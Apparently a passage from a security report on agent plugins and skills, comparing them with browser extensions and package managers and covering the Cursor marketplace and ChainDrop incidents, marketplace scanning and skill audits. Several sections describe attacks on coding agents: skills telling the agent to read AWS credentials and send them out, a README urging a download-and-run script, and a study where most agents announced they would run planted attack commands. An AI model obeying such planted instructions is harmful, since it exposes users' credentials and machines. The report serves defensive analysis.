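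Another weakness of Codex's hook review is that it doesn't cover the script a hook runs, as Datadog Security Labs confirmed. Datadog also found that after a user trusted a project folder, Codex started the project's local MCP server before the first prompt, without a second review. Datadog tested project folders, so this isn't direct evidence about plugin updates, but OpenAI's guide also describes the review only for hooks.

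| Change in an update | Chrome extension | Claude Code plugin | Codex plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power or component | Disabled until the user accepts, if it triggers a new warning | Notice suggesting a reload | New hooks skipped until the user trusts them; no similar review documented for servers |
| New code, with the same permissions or components | No question | Notice suggesting a reload | No question unless a hook's definition changes |

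Google's *Extension reference* for Gemini CLI describes a confirmation at installation, which the user can skip with a `--consent` option, but doesn't specify whether an update that adds a server triggers another one. An extension's author can also name a new repository in the manifest. Gemini CLI then checks that address for updates and moves the installation there automatically. This helps when a project changes hosts, but somebody who had taken over the old repository could also use it to move installations to a repository of their own.

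### What browser permissions miss

The second row of the table shows the main weakness of Chrome's model. Permissions belong to the extension, regardless of who controls it. If the developer of Maya's extension sold it or had a password stolen, whoever took control could publish different code and use every permission she had already granted, possibly including one that an earlier version had dropped. Chrome would not need to ask for her approval unless the new code required extra access.

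Authors also have an incentive to request broad access at the start. An extension that can already read every site never triggers a prompt for a new one, so it avoids Idrees's problem. Under Google's policy, authors should request only what the extension's main function needs. Users probably don't enforce this themselves, since few of the Android users in Felt and colleagues' study paid attention to permissions.

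Researchers have measured some evidence of harm within these limits. Liu and colleagues cite research that identified 4,410 Chrome extensions stealing search queries and another 1,349 with a cross-site scripting flaw, which can let an attacker run a script in a page the user trusts. They don't give the number of extensions examined, so readers can't tell from these counts how common either problem is. Permissions can't prevent the query theft, because an extension allowed to read search pages can copy the queries without breaking out of the sandbox or asking for anything else.

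Store review should catch some of this, but reviewers may have to recognise new copies of extensions they have already rejected. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which many rule-breaking browser extensions resembled previously vetted ones and stayed available after being discovered.

The sandbox still makes the worst case much less severe. A malicious extension with access to every site could read Maya's email and perhaps take over her accounts, but it couldn't install a program that keeps running after she removes the extension.

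### Editor extensions

Code editor extensions are a closer match for agent plugins. An extension for VS Code, or for a derived editor such as Cursor, usually runs with the user's own access to files, programs and the network. Liu and colleagues list editor (IDE) plugins as having full access in their table, although they refer at one point to "browser/IDE sandboxes". The security company Koi also describes editor extensions as having full system access, including to SSH keys and cloud credentials.

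Research that Liu and colleagues cite found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,000 VS Code extensions. They attribute the behaviour to negligence, so the figure isn't a count of malware.

Cursor and several other editors get their extensions from Open VSX, a public registry associated with the Eclipse Foundation. The foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) reported that developers had accidentally exposed publishing tokens in public repositories, and that a small number of these tokens could have let an attacker publish or modify extensions. In June 2026, Pluto Security (2026) described a campaign that didn't need a stolen token. The attackers republished legitimate extensions on Open VSX under unrelated accounts with a small malicious change to the code, and often linked to the real project's repository.

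Editors sometimes make such copies easier to find. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity recommended extensions whose names nobody had registered on Open VSX. Koi claimed some of the names before an attacker could and uploaded harmless placeholders. More than 500 people or machines installed the PostgreSQL placeholder, although it had no icon and its description said what it was. That is far fewer than the millions in Koi's headline, but it is decent evidence that developers will install almost anything their editor recommends.

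An extension's description can also be false. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* reports an analysis by the security company Manifold. According to some listings, values from users' automated build systems stayed on the machine, but the code sent them elsewhere. Manifold found no theft of source code or credentials.

### The altered Claude Code extension

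In October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. This editor extension connects Claude Code to Cursor and is not a plugin that Claude Code itself loads. Cursor has a separate marketplace for agent plugins and says the attack didn't affect plugins from there.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack began when Fireworks, which supplied Cursor with model training and inference, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, a few of which contained credentials. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor used and found more data there. The attacker then used another stolen credential to place the altered extensions directly on the cache that served the marketplace.

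Open VSX, the marketplace's source, never had the malicious files, so anyone who checked the extension there would have found nothing wrong. A developer who installed it through Cursor was relying on Anthropic, Open VSX, Cursor and Fireworks, but had no reason to know that Fireworks was involved.

Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October gives the exposure period as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time that day, just over 11 hours. The notice lists version 2.1.313. Cursor's fuller account of 13 November also lists 2.1.312, so a user of that version who checked only the version number in the first notice could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

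The altered extension collected details such as the user's name, working directories and Git email address, and sent them to the attacker's server. It collected the names of environment variables but not, according to the notice, their values. It also added the attacker's SSH key to the user's list of authorised keys and tried to open a tunnel through which the attacker could log in. Background scripts retried the tunnel about once a minute.

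The login usually failed because the code contained errors and because, on most machines, the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the SSH service. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users were affected, counting everyone who requested the cached versions that day and might have received the malicious build. The attacker must have entered far fewer machines, if any.

Cursor removed the altered copies, took the whole marketplace offline and got the attacker's server shut down. It then checked the other extensions, replaced its credentials and rebuilt the marketplace. It published scripts to clean affected machines, because uninstalling the extension could leave the background scripts running. Cursor blocked the last activity it saw from the attacker, on 1 November.

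A Chrome-style sandbox would have stopped the extension from changing the SSH keys or leaving those scripts behind. A permission prompt might not have helped, because Claude Code legitimately needs to edit files and run commands, and an altered version could have worked within permissions its users had already accepted.

### Which controls could carry over

Agent clients could adopt Chrome's update prompt without a sandbox. Claude Code already compiles a list of components for most installation screens, so it could compare the old list with the new one and hold back an update that adds a hook, server or monitor. The prompt would be most useful when an update makes an instructions-only plugin run a program. It wouldn't appear if an existing hook started reading SSH keys, and users who ignored it would miss fixes, as the Mozilla developer feared. Asking only about new kinds of access would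 at least keep the prompts rare.

Declared permissions are harder to transfer to plugins. Red Hat (2026) recommends that plugin authors publish a document stating what the plugin reads and which commands send data elsewhere. Users and reviewers can compare the plugin's behaviour with this document, but it doesn't restrict what the plugin can do. Chrome blocks an extension from reading a site it hasn't declared, whereas a hook on Maya's machine can read an undeclared file. A reassuring description also doesn't show that a plugin is safe, since the counterfeit editor extensions had them too.

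A client can enforce a declaration where the client controls what the component receives. Gemini CLI, for example, filters sensitive environment variables and passes an extension only standard safe ones and those listed in its manifest. It also ignores any rule in an extension that would approve tool calls without the user's confirmation. Other clients could copy both measures fairly easily. The measures would still leave gaps, because a server that doesn't receive a password in an environment variable may still find it in a file.

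Remote servers already offer a rough equivalent of optional permissions. Maya can use release-helper's changelog skill without signing in to the deployment company, and grant that access only when she is ready to publish. This works because the company can refuse requests from anyone who hasn't signed in. Nothing similar restricts a local server unless the client confines it, so a temporary permission like `activeTab` would do little to limit what the server can access.

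A marketplace could also require authors to put all of a plugin's code in the package, as the Chrome Web Store does. Reviewers could then read the complete program, although without a sandbox a hook could still download another one later. A larger problem is that Chrome's rule wouldn't cover much of what influences an agent. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remotely hosted code as anything the browser executes from outside the extension's own files, excluding data. The web page behind AIR's brand-landingpage skill would count as data under that definition because a browser would only have displayed its text, but agents followed that text as instructions.

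## Comparison with package managers

Package managers are a closer precedent for agent plugins than Chrome is. These tools, such as npm for JavaScript and pip for Python, fetch reusable code from a public registry, and developers were using them to install strangers' code without a sandbox long before agent plugins existed. A series of attacks has recently led the tools' maintainers to change what happens during an installation.

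### What installing a package trusts

When Maya runs `npm install` for one package, she relies on the people who wrote that package and everything it needs. Most packages call code from other packages, known as dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. npm installs the whole tree. If a package has three dependencies, each of those has four, and each of those has two, Maya asks for one package and gets 40 (1 + 3 + 12 + 24).

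She also relies on the registry to send the right files and to keep strangers out of the authors' accounts. Anyone can open an account on npm's registry or PyPI, the main Python registry, and new versions normally become available within minutes, without review.

Some packages include an installation script, for example to compile code for the user's machine. The script runs with the user's full access. In Python, pip runs code from a package if it has to build the package from source, but it only unpacks a wheel, which is a ready-built archive.

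The Linux distribution Debian puts more people between the author and the user. A maintainer, who is often not the program's author, prepares each package, and new versions normally spend several days in a development branch first. A new stable release comes out about every two years and mostly keeps the versions it shipped with, apart from security and other important fixes. Users get older software, but they rely on one organisation with rules about who may upload, instead of on hundreds of unrelated accounts.

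Debian's reviewers do not check every line of code, and they missed a backdoor in the xz compression project in 2024. A maintainer who had spent about two years earning the project's trust added it, and it got into Debian's testing and unstable branches. A developer noticed it before it reached a stable release. Debian packages can also run installation scripts with administrator rights, which npm scripts usually lack. Debian's advantage comes from who prepares a package and how long it waits before a stable release, not from limits on what the package can do.

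Most plugin marketplaces are closer to npm than to Debian, because an author can publish a new version without anyone's approval. A catalogue is a little closer to Debian if its owner reads each commit before pinning it.

### Worms and new defaults

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It ran from an installation script, searched the machine for credentials, and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. A second version followed in November.

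pnpm, an alternative to npm, had already closed this route. Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, reported in January 2025 that it would no longer run dependencies' scripts without permission, a change that some users disliked because it broke their existing projects. pnpm later applied the same block to packages from Git repositories, according to Kochan, in *pnpm 10.26*. In April 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that pnpm 11 would also wait a day before installing any newly published version.

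npm followed in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12 skips dependencies' installation scripts unless the project allows them, and refuses dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses. The Git rule closes a less obvious hole. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could use its own configuration file to replace the Git program, and so run code even if the user had turned scripts off.

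| | npm 12 | pnpm | Claude Code plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs without a call from the user's program | Skips dependencies' installation scripts unless the project allows them | Fails the installation until someone reviews the scripts | Runs hooks and local servers once the plugin is active |
| New versions | No delay by default | One-day delay | No waiting period for review in Anthropic's guide |
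| Code from Git repositories | Refused unless the user allows it | Refused for indirect dependencies | The usual source |

Robert notes that npm has offered a release delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default. The other defaults for npm and pnpm come from GitHub's announcements and pnpm's *Build Settings*.

About four weeks after npm 12 came out, another worm hit npm. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) counted 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages, published in under four hours on 4 August. The attacker had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account and started with keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. The attacker left keyv's compiled library unchanged from the previous release but added two files and one line that ran a script before installation, so somebody who read only the library's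 code would have found nothing wrong.

npm 12 would have skipped that script, but many machines were presumably still running an older version. pnpm's delay would have helped too, because npm withdrew the malicious keyv about 100 minutes after it appeared. The figure in the title of Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, measures how often people normally download the affected packages. Far fewer can have installed a malicious version in the time available.

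A delay works only if somebody examines new versions while everyone else waits. This is a fairly safe assumption for npm, since several security companies scan releases as they appear, and StepSecurity flagged these within minutes. The delay also holds back fixes. GitHub says its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security updates. Claude Code could add a similar wait to plugin updates without changing the plugin format.

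A more basic limit of blocking installation scripts is that malicious code can still run when the user runs the package, which is presumably why they installed it. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a worm that spread through npm and PyPI at the same time in September 2026 waited for developers to run the code normally.

### An installation script and a session-start hook

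An npm installation script normally runs once for each version, while a session-start hook can run every time the user opens or resumes a session. If Maya starts five sessions a day and works 220 days a year, release-helper's check for unreleased changes runs 1,100 times a year.

The repetition matters because her machine changes. A script that ran on Monday can't read an access key she creates on Thursday, but a hook can.

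A malicious script can get around this by leaving something behind. ChainDrop's attacker added a Claude Code session-start hook to keyv's repository, along with a VS Code task that ran when somebody opened the folder. Likhith found that the worm later pushed the same kind of files into its victims' repositories. A developer who cloned one and trusted the folder could run the malware without installing any package. Elastic reports that the worm made these commits under the author name "claude" with the message "chore: update config", which would look routine in a project where an agent often commits code.

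A determined attacker may need to run code only once, so the difference between an installation script and a hook matters more when the author is honest but careless. A bug in a hook recurs each time the hook runs, rather than only once at installation.

npm now blocks the script that runs once, even for a package the user asked for by name, while Claude Code runs the hook without a further question. There is a practical reason for the difference. Most npm packages work without an installation script, but some plugins, such as Superpowers, depend on their hooks. Blocking every plugin's hooks would therefore break more than npm's change did, though Codex accepts that cost.

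### How a small plugin takes on a package tree

A plugin can also bring in npm's whole system of dependencies. Anthropic's plugin reference includes a sample session-start hook for plugins whose servers need npm packages. It works as follows:

1. The hook compares the plugin's `package.json`, the file that lists the packages it needs, with a copy in the plugin's data folder.
2. If the copy is missing or different, the hook replaces it and runs `npm install` there.
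3. If the installation fails, the hook deletes the copy, so the next session tries again.

This is sensible because the data folder survives plugin updates, so the user doesn't have to download the same packages repeatedly. But a plugin with one short server file and a three-line list of packages can run code from dozens of people. In the earlier calculation, release-helper relied on five parties, one of whom maintained a library for the build server. Replacing that library with a dependency tree that has 20 maintainers raises the total to 24. If each party has the same invented 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise rises from 9.6% to 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. The true rate for an average maintainer is surely much lower than 2%.

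The sample hook copies `package.json` but not a lockfile, which would record the exact versions to install. `package.json` usually gives ranges, such as `^6.1.0`, which accepts any version from 6.1.0 up to but not including 7.0.0. Suppose release-helper's build server needed the package flat-cache in that range, and Maya first started the server at 10:30 UTC on 4 August. npm would probably have chosen flat-cache 6.1.24, which ChainDrop's attacker had published 19 minutes earlier. With an older npm, the worm would have run. Reading every file in release-helper and pinning its commit would not have prevented this.

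After the first installation, npm writes its own lockfile in the data folder, so Maya's dependency versions mostly stay the same until release-helper's author changes `package.json`. This protects her from later attacks, but she also misses later fixes. A colleague who installs the same commit a week later may get a different dependency tree.

npm 12's script block is weaker here than in a project Maya manages herself. npm records which dependencies may run scripts in `package.json`, and the hook copies that file from the plugin. The plugin's author has therefore made the decision for her. A hostile author gains little from this, because the hook can already run anything. The likelier problem is an honest author who allows one dependency's script and doesn't notice when someone takes over that dependency.

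An author could fix much of this by including a lockfile, having the hook compare and copy it too, and running `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the lockfile lists. Another example in the same reference would need a separate fix because it starts a server with `npx @company/mcp-server`. `npx` fetches the package if necessary and runs it, and the command doesn't specify a version.

### What each record proves

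Package managers have several ways to check a package, and people often describe them all as making it "verified". They prove different things.

A lockfile fixes the version of every dependency, including indirect ones, so an installation that follows it uses versions somebody chose earlier. If one of those versions is malicious, everyone who installs from the lockfile gets it.

Most lockfiles also contain a content hash for each package. A matching hash proves that the downloaded file is the one recorded earlier, but doesn't identify who made it. In March 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of the Python library litellm directly to PyPI. *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, points out that the hashes for these versions were valid, because they were computed from the malicious files.

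A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed a file's exact contents. npm's registry signs the packages it distributes, so a valid registry signature proves that npm accepted the file under that name and version. npm would also sign a malicious upload from a stolen account. Debian signs an index of its packages and their hashes, which proves that the files came from Debian's archive.

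A provenance record is a signed statement of which build service produced a package, and from which repository and commit. If users had required these records, they would have detected the litellm upload, because its files didn't come from the project's usual build process. According to PyPI's documentation, which calls such a record an attestation, it shows where a package came from but not whether to trust it.

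Two attacks in 2026 show how a package can have valid provenance and still be malicious. In May, according to Appwrite, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools. They had planted code in a cache that the project's publishing process reused. SLSA (2026), the project that defines levels of provenance, rates npm's provenance at Build Level 2 and says that a build system meeting Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers.

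Level 3 would not have protected keyv, because the attacker put malicious code in the real repository and let the project's own process publish it. The provenance record correctly listed the attacker's commit. Checking who had approved that commit might have caught the attack, but provenance doesn't cover approval.

| Record | What a successful check proves | Equivalent for plugins |
|---|---|---|
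| Lockfile | The installation uses the versions chosen earlier | No field for one in Claude Code's manifest or Agent Plugins 1.0 |
| Content hash | The files match the ones recorded | A commit identifier, if the client checks it |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these contents | None required by Agent Plugins 1.0, and no code signing in Claude Code's marketplace |
| Provenance | Which service built the package, from which commit | None for the plugin as a whole |

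Commit pins are the strongest of these for plugins, although Plugin4Shell showed that several clients weren't checking them. Claude Code's manifest lets an author limit a dependency to a range such as `~2.1.0`, but a range still allows the files to change. Some developers have started to fill the gap themselves. For example, *ski*, a small tool for installing skills, records them in a lockfile and shows the user what has changed before updating one.

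Provenance mainly connects a finished package to its source. A plugin that the client copies straight from a Git repository has no separate build to connect, so the lack of provenance is less serious there. It is more serious when the plugin's server comes from npm. Red Hat notes that plugins published through npm or PyPI can use the provenance those registries already support.

### Code and instructions as dependencies

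All of these records rely on the assumption that an unchanged file will keep doing the same thing, which is roughly true of ordinary code. A function that reformats a date may behave differently on another machine, but a developer can trace the reason, and the function usually runs only when another part of the program calls it.

A skill has no such fixed meaning. Suppose `prepare-release` tells the agent to "remove anything left over from old builds". In one project, the agent deletes a folder of compiled files. In another, it deletes a folder called `old-builds` that contains the only copies of earlier releases. The skill file and its hash are identical in both projects, and the author meant no harm. The result depends on the project, on what Maya said earlier in the session, and on the model. If Anthropic releases a new model, the same skill may do something different without any change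 to the plugin. Even with the same model, running it again may not produce the same action.

This is partly why scanners can't judge a skill's prose. They can find every mention of `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's tools keep access keys, but a deployment skill may have a good reason to mention it. In Red Hat's example, the malicious version of a skill that checks a project's configuration tells the agent to read the same file "for accurate environment detection" and send the contents to an outside address. A reviewer has to judge whether the task justifies the request, and two careful reviewers might disagree about a less obvious instruction.

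Code scanners have limits too. ChainDrop's main file was 727 kilobytes of deliberately scrambled code, and few people could have learned much by reading it. But Likhith could run it in an instrumented sandbox, record what it tried to do and decrypt the data it tried to send. Running a skill in a sandbox, by contrast, shows only what one model did on one occasion. A skill is otherwise the safer dependency, since most people can read it and a model may refuse to follow it.

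Some packages now include skills as well as code, so package managers have to handle both. Since version 12.11, pnpm has let a project decide separately whether each package may run build scripts and which of its skills pnpm may link into the agent's folders. In pnpm's example, the database tool drizzle-kit may run build scripts and supply two named skills, `guide` and `migrate`. This is more selective than Claude Code's single approval for a plugin. But the setting lists skills by name, so an update could presumably change the text of `guide` without new approval.

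Even a package without a skill can contain instructions for an agent. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a package whose README, the introductory file in most projects, recommends downloading a script and running it immediately "for best performance". An agent setting up the project might follow this suggestion where a developer might not. npm's script block wouldn't apply, because the agent would run the command itself.

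Monperrus wrote a Claude Code hook that parses each shell command and blocks this pattern. It stopped all five variants in his test and allowed two ordinary commands, though he didn't test how often an agent would obey the README. The hook still allows an agent to download the script with one command and run it with the next. Monperrus regards that as a modest improvement, because the file is then on disk, where somebody could read it before it runs.

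## How marketplaces review plugins, and what audits have found

Few users will open a script before it runs. A marketplace could review it once for everyone who installs it, but many don't. According to Li and colleagues, the major community marketplaces for skills, which list hundreds of thousands of packages, require no security review before publication.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of extension that OpenAI introduced in 2023, had stricter rules. They had to pass automated and human checks before they appeared in OpenAI's store. They were also easier to review, because each plugin ran on its provider's server and its manifest listed every operation it could perform. Reviewers therefore had a finite list to check and no code that would run on the user's machine. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024 after few developers or users had adopted it. Li and colleagues attribute this partly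 to the format's inability to describe long procedures, which skills describe well.

### What each marketplace checks

Anthropic chooses the plugins in its official marketplace at its own discretion. Its submission forms lead only to the community marketplace, which accepts third-party plugins after they pass what Anthropic calls "automated validation and safety screening". The July 2026 guide doesn't specify what this screening looks for, whether a person reads the files, or whether new versions go through it again.

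The same guide warns that Anthropic doesn't control what plugins contain and "can't verify that they work as intended". It makes no exception for the official marketplace, although many users probably take "official" as a stronger promise.

OpenAI keeps hooks and most local servers out of its public directory, so reviewers there have fewer programs to read. But they may not be able to see a remote server's code.

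ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, has an unusually well-documented review process, which Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA describe in a paper. An author uploads a skill or links to its source, and three scanners examine it. A system called ClawScan then uses their results, the skill's origin and any moderation information to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. In nearly all cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes this decision. ClawHub also produces a "skill card" that documents the skill. Digital signing was only a proposal at the time of the paper.

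| Marketplace | Who decides | What they check | Later versions | Operator's caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, official | Anthropic | Criteria not given in its guide | Not specified | Can't verify that plugins work as intended |
| Anthropic, community | An automated screen | Validity and safety, without further detail | Catalogue pins a commit; no mention of a second screening | The same |
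| ClawHub | Mostly GPT-5.5 | Code, reputation, instructions and origin | Nearly every skill's latest version had a verdict in May 2026 | Verdicts are automated and may be wrong |

On ClawHub, 37.8% of skills had a "suspicious" verdict, which means that the user should look more closely before trusting the skill. ClawHub therefore leaves the hardest part of the decision about these skills to the user.

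A check at the source also doesn't protect the copy that users download, as October's attack on Cursor's extension marketplace showed.

### A review, step by step

A marketplace reviewing release-helper as thoroughly as it could would start with an inventory, because the later steps would cover only what is on that list. This is easy for most skills, since only about 20% of those in Koc and colleagues' data came with any extra files, and 10% included code. Release-helper is harder to inventory because its hooks could be in several places, commit-style is a separate package, and the build server downloads libraries that aren't in the folder.

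A code scan then searches the hooks, the build server and `bump-version` for risky patterns. ClawHub's scanner most often reported dangerous ways of running commands (1,428 skills), code that reads credentials from environment variables (1,298) and passwords or keys left in the files (1,219). Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time. But *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, argues that some flaws depend on what code means, which no fixed rule can express. For example, a hook that reads an access token to publish a release may look almost identical to one that steals the token.

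A reputation lookup compares the files with known malware. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines with services that rate web addresses. This works well for a program that somebody has already reported. It would probably have no record of `bump-version`, which is new, and it can't detect a harmful instruction written in ordinary English.

A language model can judge whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose, as NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector does for ClawHub. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a narrower detector, which scores a skill's Markdown text and sends high-scoring skills to a person. The detector would read `prepare-release` but not the build server's code. Text under review can also contain instructions for the model reviewing it, so Tencent's tool treats everything it audits as untrusted.

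The marketplace could also run the plugin in a sandbox and record which files it opens and where it sends data. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate method, but too resource-intensive to apply easily to a whole registry. It can still miss harm that occurs only on a certain date or operating system. Without an account at the deployment company, the tester might see only the remote server's sign-in page.

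Finally, a human reviewer can ask why a plugin that writes changelogs needs a build server. People are better than scanners at such questions, but they are slow. All six steps cover the plugin only as it was on the day of the review. The Next Web reported that AIR's brand-landingpage skill had passed its scans before AIR changed the page it linked to.

### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

A vulnerable skill has a weakness somebody could exploit, a suspicious one has features that need explaining, and a malicious one is meant to do harm. Headlines about audits often mix the three, partly because even the people who run registries find the boundaries unclear.

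ClawHub's own cases show how hard it is to classify skills. A skill called granola uses the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because it discloses what it does. A skill for controlling Roku televisions came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, yet ClawScan rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, with little disclosure and no clear access control. A browser skill got a malicious verdict for promoting ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, although the person who installs it may want that ability and isn't necessarily the victim.

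*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring intent and capability separately. It cites a study by Nöther and others in which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that would carry out a malicious action. The researchers had searched for such configurations, so the result doesn't mean that most popular skills are dangerous as installed.

The best-known audit is by Liu and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. Removing duplicates, very short files and skills whose repositories no longer existed left 31,132. They combined code rules with language-model classifiers to check these for 14 patterns of prompt injection, data theft, excessive privilege and supply-chain risk, and found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the skills.

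Liu and colleagues classify all of these as vulnerabilities, but say their detector can't reliably distinguish malicious code from careless or merely risky code. The 26.1% includes both skills that don't fix the version of a library and skills that hide their code and steal passwords. In a smaller categorised sample, the rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, whose purpose is often to provide attack code. The 5.2% of skills with high-severity patterns is a better guide to possible malice. The researchers say these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but they assigned severity to each pattern in advance and didn't establish what each skill's author meant to do.

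Within its broad definition, the total seems fairly sound. In a check against skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of the detector's findings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the corrected share is:

26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but the result may still be biased. The repositories for 7,353 of the collected skills were already gone, and malicious skills are presumably more likely than others to disappear.

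The study's other widely quoted result is that skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable than skills with only instructions. The figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when a problem is this common. If 20% of instruction-only skills were vulnerable, for example, an odds ratio of 2.12 would put the rate for skills with scripts at about 35%, or 1.7 times as high.

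The security company Snyk (2026) found critical flaws in 13.4% of the skills in its ToxicSkills audit. It warned that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing one, but this would be true only if people chose skills at random, and most installations probably go to a few popular skills. A developer's blog post, *Third-Party Claude Skills Could Backdoor Your Code*, reports that Snyk sampled 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Snyk's headline gives 1,467 malicious payloads, which is 37% of the sample. Snyk found prompt injection in a similar share of skills, so the headline probably counts skills with some finding rather than confirmed attacks.

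Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or 11.9%. By 16 February 2026 it had found 824 among more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, as Koi notes, but the share had fallen to at most 7.7%. Koi's blog post attributes 335 of the first 341 to one campaign, known as ClawHavoc. The 11.9% therefore mostly reflects how much one group had uploaded to a young registry.

In a follow-up study, Liu and others checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed only 157 as malicious, according to *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

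| Audit | Skills | Broader warning | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% with a risky pattern | Not confirmed; 5.2% with a high-severity pattern |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical flaw | 76 payloads, or at most 1.9% of skills |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | None given | 341, or 11.9% |
| Liu and others, follow-up | 98,380 | None given | 157, or 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 37.8% suspicious | 206, or 0.3%, by automated verdict |

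The malicious shares differ by a factor of about 75, partly because confirming harmful behaviour is much harder than spotting a bad pattern. Timing also contributed, because Koi counted during a large campaign, while Koc and colleagues took their snapshot on 31 May, when the registry was several times larger and had presumably removed many of the skills that Koi reported. For someone installing a skill from a large registry today, a figure below 1% is probably more accurate than Koi's 11.9%, but nobody has weighted these rates by how often people install each skill.

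### How far scanners agree

The three scanners on ClawHub rarely flag the same skills. At least one of them flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, or 52.8%. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three.

Koc and colleagues measure the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number at least one flagged. A result of 1 would mean they flagged exactly the same skills. The highest result for any pair was 0.104.

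They also use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

VirusTotal and the code scanner agreed on 87.4% of skills, but each flagged fewer than 8%, so they would have agreed on 86.7% even if they had flagged skills at random at those rates. Their kappa was about 0.054, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The other pairs scored 0.045 and 0.082.

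Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners looking at different things, as their results for each verdict show:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by code scanner | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

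VirusTotal mostly finds malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector finds instructions that request too much authority or disclose too little. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, so a marketplace that blocked a skill only when all three scanners flagged it would stop at most 14 of them. A marketplace that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would lose more than half its catalogue and still let through 50 malicious skills.

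These figures don't show which scanner is right. ClawScan's verdicts come from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so when a suspicious verdict matches SkillSpector's, the model may only have repeated SkillSpector's finding. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this, call their labels a "silver standard" and propose that people review the disputed cases. Some of them work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, although the paper openly reports how rarely SkillSpector flags malicious skills.

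In their data, warnings about data exfiltration, meaning data leaving the machine, apply to 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones, so such a warning is a weak sign of trouble. They write that the warnings are slightly more common among clean skills, but they are comparing counts (1,196 clean and 996 suspicious), and there are many more clean skills. The warning would still be a poor reason to block a skill, since legitimate skills may also need to send data somewhere, such as an email summary.

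### Would the agent refuse?

If a malicious skill gets through review, the model might still refuse to follow it. Yang and colleagues tested this with Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They took 471 real attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a library that companies use to test their defences, and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file told the agent to run the command as a "mandatory preflight" step before starting work.

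The researchers put each file in a project and asked the agent to build a simple web app. They turned off approval prompts and gave each run 120 seconds. They excluded runs in which the agent produced no output, leaving 5,629.

Yang and colleagues report success rates of 95.5–96.1% for Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% for Qwen Code. Success here usually means that the agent said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. The researchers attribute this to their set-up, in which the time limit and the sandbox often stopped the agent after it had announced its plan. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how often an agent would have decided against running the command after inspecting it.

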